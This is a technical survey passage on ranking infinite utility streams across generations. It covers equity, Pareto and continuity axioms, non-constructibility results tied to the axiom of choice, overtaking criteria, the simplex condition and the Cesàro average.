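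Svensson had proved in 1980 that such orders exist. He started from the Suppes-Sen grading principle, which leaves many pairs unranked. He then applied a lemma, published by Edward Szpilrajn in 1930, that any transitive ranking with gaps can be extended to a complete one that keeps all its strict preferences and ties. Roughly, the method is to take an unranked pair, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, ...), declare one stream better, add whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat with the next unranked pair. The finished order satisfies both conditions because the Suppes-Sen principle already did.

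The lemma does not determine which of the two streams to put first. Some extensions rank (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) higher and others rank (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, ...) higher, and there are uncountably many pairs to settle. Assuming that they can all be settled at once, without a rule, requires the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. Fleurbaey and Michel (2003), in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion*, conjectured that the axiom is unavoidable, so that no order satisfying finite anonymity and even weak Pareto can be described explicitly.

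Two economists independently confirmed the conjecture by different methods. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, used probability. The idea is easiest to follow with two welfare levels and strong Pareto. Tossing a coin for every generation produces a random stream x, and a second round of tosses produces a stream y. Suppose there is a definite probability that the order ranks x strictly above y.

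1. Swapping finitely many generations in either stream does not affect which one ranks higher. By a theorem of probability, the Hewitt-Savage zero-one law, the probability must then be 0 or 1.
2. Since x and y came about in the same way, x is as likely to beat y as y is to beat x. Both probabilities cannot be 1, so both are 0, and x and y tie with probability 1.
3. Now turn over generation 1's coin in x. The new stream is just as random as the old one, so it also ties with y with probability 1. The old and new streams therefore tie with each other.
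4. But they differ in one generation only, so by strong Pareto one of them is strictly better.

The set of pairs in which x beats y is therefore *non-measurable*, meaning that it is too irregular to have a probability. With utility levels in [0, 1], a similar argument needs only weak Pareto.

The existence of non-measurable sets is known to depend on the axiom of choice. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model satisfies the other usual axioms and dependent choice, which allows an infinite series of choices made one after another and suffices for almost all of formal economics. No equitable Paretian order exists in that model, so nobody can prove from those axioms that one exists. Zame added that even with the full axiom of choice, no ranking that can be defined by a formula of set theory can be proved to satisfy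 both conditions.

Zame also argued, wrongly, that any equitable ranking must fail to rank almost all pairs strictly. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, found the mistake and modified Svensson's construction slightly to obtain an equitable, strongly Paretian order under which two randomly drawn streams tie with probability 0. Zame had shown that neither the set of pairs where x beats y nor the set where y beats x contains a measurable set of positive probability, and had inferred the same of their union. The inference is valid if the sets are measurable, as step 2 assumes, so his results about explicit description stand.

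Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, used combinatorics. Frank Ramsey proved in 1928 that however one colours the pairs of whole numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. This can fail if one colours infinite sets of numbers instead of pairs. A colouring of infinite sets is *non-Ramsey* if every infinite set has infinite subsets of both colours. No such colouring exists in Solovay's model.

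Lauwers shows how an equitable Paretian order would produce a non-Ramsey set. Any infinite set of dates n1, n2, n3, ... in increasing order defines two streams. The first gives 1 to the generations from n1 up to but not including n2, from n3 up to but not including n4, and so on. The second gives 1 to those from n2 up to but not including n3, from n4 up to but not including n5, and so on. The set of dates is coloured red if the second stream is better and blue if it is not. If the set is red, deleting n1 makes the old second stream the new first one. The new second stream is the old first one without its opening stretch of ones, so it is no better than the old first one, and the smaller set is blue. If the set is blue, a more careful deletion gives a red subset. Lauwers notes the irony that the concept goes back to Ramsey, who in the same year called discounting indefensible.

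When the only utility levels are 0 and 1, his theorem assumes less than Zame's, since it requires a strict ranking only when infinitely many generations gain. Weak Pareto would be too weak an assumption here, because it is satisfied by an explicit rule that ranks (1, 1, 1, ...) above all other streams and treats the others as equally good.

In his survey Lauwers concludes that Svensson's proof "contributes almost nothing" to the discussion of how streams should be ordered. He compares it with the well-known proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which established that a fixed point exists without locating it. Mathematicians later found procedures for locating the fixed point, but no comparable procedure is possible for Svensson's orders. Lauwers is right as far as guidance goes, since someone who asks whether (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) is better than (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, ...) learns nothing from the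 fact that some equitable orders rank it higher and others do not. But the proof does establish that completeness, finite anonymity and strong Pareto are consistent with one another, given the axiom of choice, so an opponent of equal treatment cannot dismiss the combination as incoherent.

### Asking less of Pareto

The weaker the Pareto condition, the more sets of welfare levels allow an anonymous social welfare function. Dubey and colleagues collect the results up to 2021. The left column of the table shows which generations must gain, with none losing, before the function has to rise.

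| Generations that gain | Sets of welfare levels that allow a function |
|---|---|
| At least one (strong Pareto) | None with two or more levels |
| Infinitely many | None with two or more levels |
| A share of the first n that stays above some positive number as n grows | Finite sets only |
| A share of the first n that approaches 1 | Finite sets only |
| All (weak Pareto) | Sets that contain no copy of the integers |

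A set of levels contains a copy of the integers if some part of it has neither a lowest nor a highest member. The interval [0, 1] contains one, since the levels strictly between 0 and 1 have no lowest or highest member. The levels 1, 2, 3, ... do not. For them one can use the minimum, since the lowest level rises if every generation is better off.

*A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, October 2026) filled the gap between the last two rows. *Almost weak Pareto* requires a strict ranking whenever nobody is worse off and all but finitely many generations are better off. The minimum violates it, because it is 1 for both (1, 3, 3, 3, ...) and (1, 2, 2, 2, ...). A function that satisfies this stronger condition still exists for exactly the same sets of welfare levels as before, those without a copy of the integers.

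Their function for the levels 1, 2, 3, ... compares two streams by counting the generations at each level. The stream with fewer generations at level 1 is better. If the numbers are equal, level 2 decides, then level 3, and so on, but once a level occurs infinitely often in both streams, they tie. In the example, each stream has one generation at level 1, but the first has none at level 2 and the second has infinitely many, so the first is better. The rule is lexicographic, but real numbers can still represent it, because the counts are whole numbers or infinity and a countable list of benchmarks is enough to separate any two streams of different value.

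A serious drawback of the rule is that it also ignores every infinite reshuffle, so it cannot distinguish a stream with 99 happy generations in every hundred from a stream with one in every hundred. If the set of levels is finite, the kind of function in the third row of the table is better, because it must rank the first stream higher.

Dubey and Laguzzi show that if the set of utility levels contains a copy of the integers, as [0, 1] does, no function satisfies finite anonymity and almost weak Pareto, and no order that satisfies them has an explicit description. Under these two conditions, a planner who ranks streams with an order instead of a function therefore still has no explicit rule to use.

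### Accepting gaps

The remaining option is to keep finite anonymity and strong Pareto and give up completeness. Lauwers recommends this in his survey, and regards the gaps in the ranking as the result of an unbiased position, not as a defect. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee add in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking* (2010) that an incomplete ranking can still narrow a set of options to a few.

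Two streams that agree from some generation onwards are easy to compare, because only finitely many generations differ and one can use whatever principle one favours for finite populations. Lauwers compares a future in which 3,001 generations have 0.3 with one in which 2,000 generations have 0.2. In both, everyone afterwards has 0.5. The total shortfall from 0.5 is 600.2 in the first and 600 in the second, so a utilitarian prefers the second, while someone who gives priority to the worst off prefers the first. Finite anonymity and strong Pareto do not determine which is better.

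*Overtaking*, which Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced in 1965, extends the utilitarian comparison to streams that differ in infinitely many generations. One stream is better than another if, from some n onwards, its total welfare over the first n generations is always higher, by a margin that does not shrink to 0. If neither stream is better in this sense, the criterion may leave them unranked.

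An example from Asheim and colleagues, with the levels halved, compares x = (0.75, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, ...) with y = (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, ...). Odd-numbered generations prefer x and even-numbered ones prefer y, so the Suppes-Sen principle cannot rank them. The first row below gives the lead of x over y after n generations. The other two rows reorder the generations in the same way for both streams.

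| Order of the generations | n = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, ... | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, ... | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, 8, ... | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

In the original order, x is always ahead by at least 0.25, so x is better. In the second order, neither stream stays ahead, so they are unranked. In the third, y is always ahead, so y is better.

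One could insist on counting generations in their natural order. Asheim and colleagues reply that if generations count equally, the order in which one counts them should make no difference. They propose a stricter version of overtaking whose rankings do not change when generations are reordered in this way, and it leaves x and y unranked.

Overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked, and these gaps are also hard to fill. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no social welfare function preserves the overtaking criterion, whatever the topology. One can complete the order by deciding, for every set of horizons n, whether a stream that is ahead at exactly those horizons ranks higher. A consistent list of such decisions is called a free ultrafilter. Proving that one exists also requires a form of the axiom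 of choice, so nobody can write one down.

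## Which forms of continuity equity allows: results from 2003 to 2026

The infimum rule treats all generations equally and is continuous in the sup topology, but it violates even weak Pareto. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel proved in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* that every order with those two properties has this defect. Estevan, Maura and Valero (2024), in *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity*, state the theorem for bounded streams with no negative levels:

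**Theorem.** No social welfare order satisfies finite anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity in the sup topology.

A variant of Diamond's construction proves it, even if levels must lie between 0 and 1. The variant leaves the end points out of his blocks, so that u = (1/2, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 7/8, ...). In the stream v, each generation t moves up by a fraction 1/(t + 1) of its distance from 1. Generation 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, generation 2 from 0.25 to 0.5, and generation 3 from 0.5 to 0.625. Every generation is better off in v than in u, but the gains shrink towards 0.

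1. Pick a date n after which all the gains are small. For each of the first n generations, pick a different block that comes later than n and climbs in very small steps.
2. Generation 1 swaps its 0.5 for the 0.75 in its block. Further swaps move the 0.5 down to its proper place, which costs each member of the block at most one small step. The other early generations do the same with their own blocks, taking the level closest to the one they have in v.
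3. The result is a finite rearrangement of u, so it is exactly as good as u. It is also close to v everywhere, because the early generations have almost reached their levels in v, and later ones differ from v only by a small gain and perhaps one small step.
4. With larger n and finer blocks, the rearrangements converge to v. By continuity v is at most as good as u, but by weak Pareto it is strictly better.

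The proof works only if the gains shrink to 0. If everyone gained at least 0.01, the rearrangements would all stay at least 0.01 away from v, because each leaves all sufficiently late generations at their old levels. The infimum rule does reward a change in which everyone gains more than some fixed positive amount.

Finite rearrangements of u also converge to any stream that agrees with u after the first million generations, however well or badly those million fare, so an equitable, sup-continuous order must rank that stream exactly as good as u. This is the idea behind a theorem of Toyotaka Sakai, which Estevan and colleagues report. Sakai's condition of "sensitivity to the present" requires that, whatever the later generations get, some change to finitely many early ones affects the ranking. No order satisfies it together with finite anonymity and sup-continuity. An order with the last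 two properties can still respond to early changes in some cases, as the infimum rule does when it ranks (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) below (1, 1, 1, ...).

Sakai also tried replacing Pareto conditions with a preference for equality. If swapping some levels changes a stream, some mixture of the old and new streams should be better than both. For (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2, ...) and (0, 1, 1/2, 1/2, ...), the equal mixture gives everyone 1/2. This condition fails in the same way, because any mixture of u with a finite rearrangement of u agrees with u from some generation onwards and so can only tie with u.

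### The simplex condition

Svensson had found a topology that permits an equitable, strongly Paretian and continuous order, but had left open whether a smaller one would do. Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra took up that question in 2008. As Estevan and colleagues recount, they considered a class of distances that share four properties and include most of those that economists use. Among its members are the product, sup and Svensson distances, and also the distances

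(d1^p + d2^p + d3^p + ...)^(1/p), capped at 1,

for every p greater than 1. With p = 2 this is the ordinary Euclidean distance.

For distances in this class, a continuous order that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto exists exactly when the *simplex condition* holds, which requires all streams whose levels sum to 1 to be at least some fixed positive distance from (0, 0, 0, ...). One can test a distance by spreading one unit of welfare evenly over more and more generations and checking whether the resulting streams get arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 0, ...).

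| Distance from (0, 0, 0, ...) | One unit over 100 generations | One unit over 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Sup | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Euclidean (p = 2) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| p = 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Svensson's | 1 | 1 |

With p = 1.1, the distance takes 10^22 generations to fall to 0.01. It still shrinks to 0, so the condition fails for every p above 1. The product distance fails more simply, because a stream with a single unit approaches the zero stream as that unit moves to later and later generations. Svensson's topology is the smallest in the class that passes.

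The condition matters because finite anonymity lets a planner take a little from many generations and give the total to one. If the many small losses are negligible under the distance used, continuity implies that the transfer is close to a pure gain, and Diamond's contradiction follows. In block 10 of Diamond's proof, 1,024 generations each lose 1/1024, so the rearranged stream is at a Euclidean distance of only 1/32 from v, but at a Svensson distance of 1.

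The proof fails under Svensson's distance whichever blocks are chosen, because swaps move welfare between generations without creating any. If v differs from u only in giving generation 1 one more unit, then the differences between v and any finite rearrangement of u add up to 1, so the distance between them is always 1.

### An order that satisfies all three conditions

One can build an order of Svensson's kind in two stages. Two streams belong to the same class if the differences between them have a finite total. Within a class, the stream with more total welfare is better. In Lauwers's example, the first stream gives 3,001 generations 0.3 each, the second gives 2,000 generations 0.2 each, and all later generations in both streams have 0.5. The second stream is better by 0.2.

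If streams x and y belong to different classes and the generations that are worse off in x lose only a finite total, all of x's class ranks above all of y's class. This test ranks neither (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) nor (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) above the other, since infinitely many generations lose a whole unit either way. Szpilrajn's lemma extends the ranking to such pairs.

Finite anonymity holds because a finite swap keeps a stream in its class and does not change its total. Strong Pareto holds because a gain either raises the total or moves the stream to a higher class. Continuity holds because any stream at a distance of less than 1 from the limit is in the same class as the limit, and within a class the totals converge whenever the streams do. Continuity therefore does not constrain how one class compares with another.

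That is also the weakness of the order, because a gain of one millionth for every generation has an infinite total, and Svensson's distance therefore counts it as a maximal change, as large as the change from 0 to 1 for everyone. If the order completed with the lemma happens to rank (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the first stream stays above the second even after its first million ones become zeros. Nobody can describe the complete order explicitly, for the reasons Zame and Lauwers found. Without the lemma, the two stages give an explicit ranking that satisfies all three conditions but is incomplete.

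Lauwers's preference for the sup topology is consistent with Banerjee and Mitra's theorem, because he was looking for a topology suited to equity and did not also require strong Pareto. Anyone who insists on strong Pareto, under which every single gain must count, has to accept a distance that makes a tiny gain for everyone enormous. Keeping the sup distance, which treats that gain as tiny, means giving up both strong and weak Pareto. Keeping it still seems easier to defend, because most people would expect "continuity" to mean continuity between neighbouring levels of general prosperity.

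### Fitting the topology to the order

The simplex condition guarantees that some equitable, strongly Paretian order is continuous, but not that all of them are. Estevan and colleagues describe an order that first counts the generations below 1/2 and prefers the stream with fewer. The following counterexample is theirs, except that later generations are at 1 instead of 0 to keep the counts finite. Let xn = (1/2 − 1/2^n, 1/2 − 1/2^n, 1, 1, ...) and y = (1/2, 0, 1, 1, ...). Each xn has two generations below 1/2 and y has one, so y is better. But the limit of the xn is (1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, ...), which has none and is better than y. The total gap between xn and the limit is 2/2^n, so the order is discontinuous even under Svensson's distance.

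Estevan and colleagues present this as a limitation of Banerjee and Mitra's result, which they say gives only a necessary condition. The theorem is about whether a continuous order exists, so the example does not contradict it. But the example shows that an order can have the right ethical properties and still not be continuous in the topology.

Their own proposal is to derive the topology from the ranking. In the simplest version, the distance from x to y is 0 if y is at least as good as x, and 1 otherwise. Taking the larger of the distances in the two directions makes any complete ranking continuous, but only because two streams are then close just when they are equally good under that ranking. This clearly illustrates what Lauwers meant by calling continuity manipulable. More refined versions also measure the size of an improvement, which may be useful, but they give no independent reason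 to accept the ranking.

### The long-run average

Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, keeps completeness and sup-continuity but weakens Pareto to *uniform Pareto*, which requires a strict ranking only if every generation gains at least some fixed positive amount. Together with continuity, uniform Pareto implies that a stream at least as good for every generation never ranks lower. This is because the stream ranks strictly higher if every generation in it gets an extra 1/k, and continuity preserves the weak ranking as 1/k goes to zero.

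The rule he arrives at ranks streams by their *Cesàro average*, the limit of the average level of the first T generations as T grows. On the streams for which this limit exists, it is the only order that satisfies uniform Pareto, finite anonymity, sup-continuity and two further axioms:

- One-generation additivity: adding the same amount to one generation's level in both streams does not affect how they compare.
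- Mean consistency: cut both streams after generation T and give everyone later the average of the first T. If the first shortened stream is at least as good as the second for every large enough T, the same holds for the full streams.

Additivity and finite anonymity together make transfers between two generations neutral. For example, suppose (0.8, 0.2, ...) and (0.6, 0.4, ...) agree from generation 3 onwards. Adding 0.4 to generation 2 in both gives (0.8, 0.6, ...) and (0.6, 0.8, ...), which tie because they differ only by a swap, so the original streams also tie. If the first T generations have a higher average in one stream than in another, such transfers can turn that advantage into an equal gain for everyone in the shortened streams. Uniform Pareto then ranks the shortened stream with the higher average above the other, and mean consistency extends the result to the full streams.

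The rule gives 0.99 to the stream with 99 happy generations in every hundred and 0.01 to the stream with one. It is also the limit of the discounted sum as the discount factor approaches 1. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), the discounted sum is 0.513 with α = 0.95 and tends to 1/2. But in the limit, every finite group of generations has zero weight, so a million generations at 0 followed by 1 forever is as good as 1 from the start. That is hard to accept from a rule meant to keep people from being ignored because of when they were born.

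Many streams have no long-run average. Nakamura notes that Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) also raise this limitation in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*. For example, if one generation at 1 precedes two at 0, four at 1, eight at 0 and so on, the running average keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3. Nakamura's axioms allow several ways of extending the rule to such streams. One is to use the lowest value to which the average keeps returning, here 1/3. If adding the same stream to both streams being compared must also leave their ranking unchanged, only certain *Banach limits* remain. These are linear rules that extend the ordinary limit to all bounded streams, and they cannot be constructed explicitly.

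### Rankings that ignore the far future

The product topology is much less demanding about late changes. Andrade and colleagues call a ranking *eventually blind* if a preference for x over y survives every sufficiently late improvement to y, even when the improvement gets larger the later it starts. Myopia requires this only for an improvement of fixed size. On the space of all bounded streams, they proved that the product topology is the largest locally convex topology whose continuous rankings are all eventually blind.

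The rule with the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... is not continuous in the product topology on this space. It is myopic but not eventually blind, because an improvement of 2^k for everyone after generation k is worth 1 however large k is. Suppose instead that a planner first converts each level z into z/(1 + z), which is always below 1, and then applies the weights. If x gives everyone 0.5 and y gives everyone 0.4, no improvement to y that starts after generation 4 can make y better than x, however large the improvement is.

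Capping levels at 1 removes the difference. On the larger space, however, the theorem implies that an economist who assumes product-continuity to guarantee that an optimal plan exists also assumes that no benefit, however large, can make up for coming too late.

### Equal treatment and stationarity without continuity

Koopmans's axioms, which include continuity, lead to discounting. In 2021 Geir Asheim, Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra studied a similar conflict between finite anonymity and stationarity. They showed that no monotone social welfare function satisfies both of these and two milder conditions. *Restricted dominance* requires (b, b, b, ...) to rank above (a, b, b, ...) whenever b is greater than a. *Limited discontinuity* allows the value of the constant stream (c, c, c, ...) to jump as c rises from 0 to 1, but requires some interval of c without jumps. They conjectured that the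 conflict would remain without limited discontinuity.

In October 2026, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti refuted the conjecture in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*. They list the rational numbers between 0 and 1, starting 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4. The stream with fewer generations below 1/2 is better. If the two streams tie, they compare the numbers of generations below 1/3, then below 2/3, and so on. As with Dubey and Laguzzi's rule for the levels 1, 2, 3, ..., real numbers can represent the resulting order.

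Stationarity holds because deleting a first generation that both streams share lowers finite counts by the same amount, 0 or 1, at each threshold and leaves infinite counts infinite. The rule also satisfies strong anonymity, which covers infinite reshuffles, because no reshuffle changes a count.

In effect, the rule has a poverty line at every rational number. The constant stream at 1/2 has no generation below 1/2, while the constant stream at 0.4999 has infinitely many, so the value jumps at 1/2 and at every other threshold. Changing the order of the list can also reverse a ranking. With 1/2 first, (0.49, 1, 1, 1, ...) ranks below (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) because one generation is below the line. With 2/3 first, it ranks above the constant stream. The function settles the conjecture and shows that a continuity condition was responsible for the conflict, but its arbitrary thresholds show why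 someone might want continuity in an ethical ranking.

### Why require continuity at all?

Basu and Mitra treated continuity as a technical axiom. Nakamura objects that continuity and completeness are "not merely technical" but also appealing as norms and possibly essential for applied work. He defends continuity on grounds of robustness, since a small change in each generation's utility should not overturn an evaluation.

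If continuity is meant to guard against measurement error, the choice of topology determines which errors it covers. The sup topology covers an error of up to 0.01 in every generation. Svensson's topology does not, because it covers only errors with a small total, and errors of up to 0.01 in every generation can add up to infinity. Nobody can expect errors about an endless future to have a small total. The product topology covers errors of any size about sufficiently distant generations, but continuity in that topology and equal treatment together make all streams tie. The argument from measurement therefore favours the sup topology.

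It is still not decisive against strong Pareto. In Diamond's proof, v is better than u because generation 1 gains and nobody loses. Small independent errors in the two streams could hide this, so a planner with only imprecise estimates might reasonably hesitate. But if the planner knows that the policies differ only in their effect on generation 1, any error about later generations is the same in both streams and cannot affect the comparison.

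The argument also appears in infinite ethics, which asks how to compare worlds with infinitely many people. Some defenders of strong anonymity appeal to continuity. Swapping one neighbouring pair after another turns (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) into (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Each finite set of swaps leaves the stream equally good, so they argue that it would be odd if the completed series made a difference. Critics reply that a notion of continuity needs an ethical justification, which its use in mathematics does not supply. The swapped streams converge in the product topology, but continuity in that topology, combined with finite anonymity, would also make (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) no better than (0, 0, 0, 0, ...).

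The critics are right that this argument for strong anonymity proves too much. In the sup topology, the swapped streams remain at distance 1 from (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), so continuity in that topology does not support the argument.

A ranking that gives up topological continuity still needs some principle about limits. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from Basu and Mitra's theorem that an infinite extension of utilitarianism cannot use a social welfare function, and considers overtaking instead. Its axioms for overtaking include "weak limiting preference", which states that one stream is better than another overall if it is better when both stop at time T, for every T. This axiom relies on counting generations in their natural order, which Asheim and colleagues reject as incompatible with treating generations equally.
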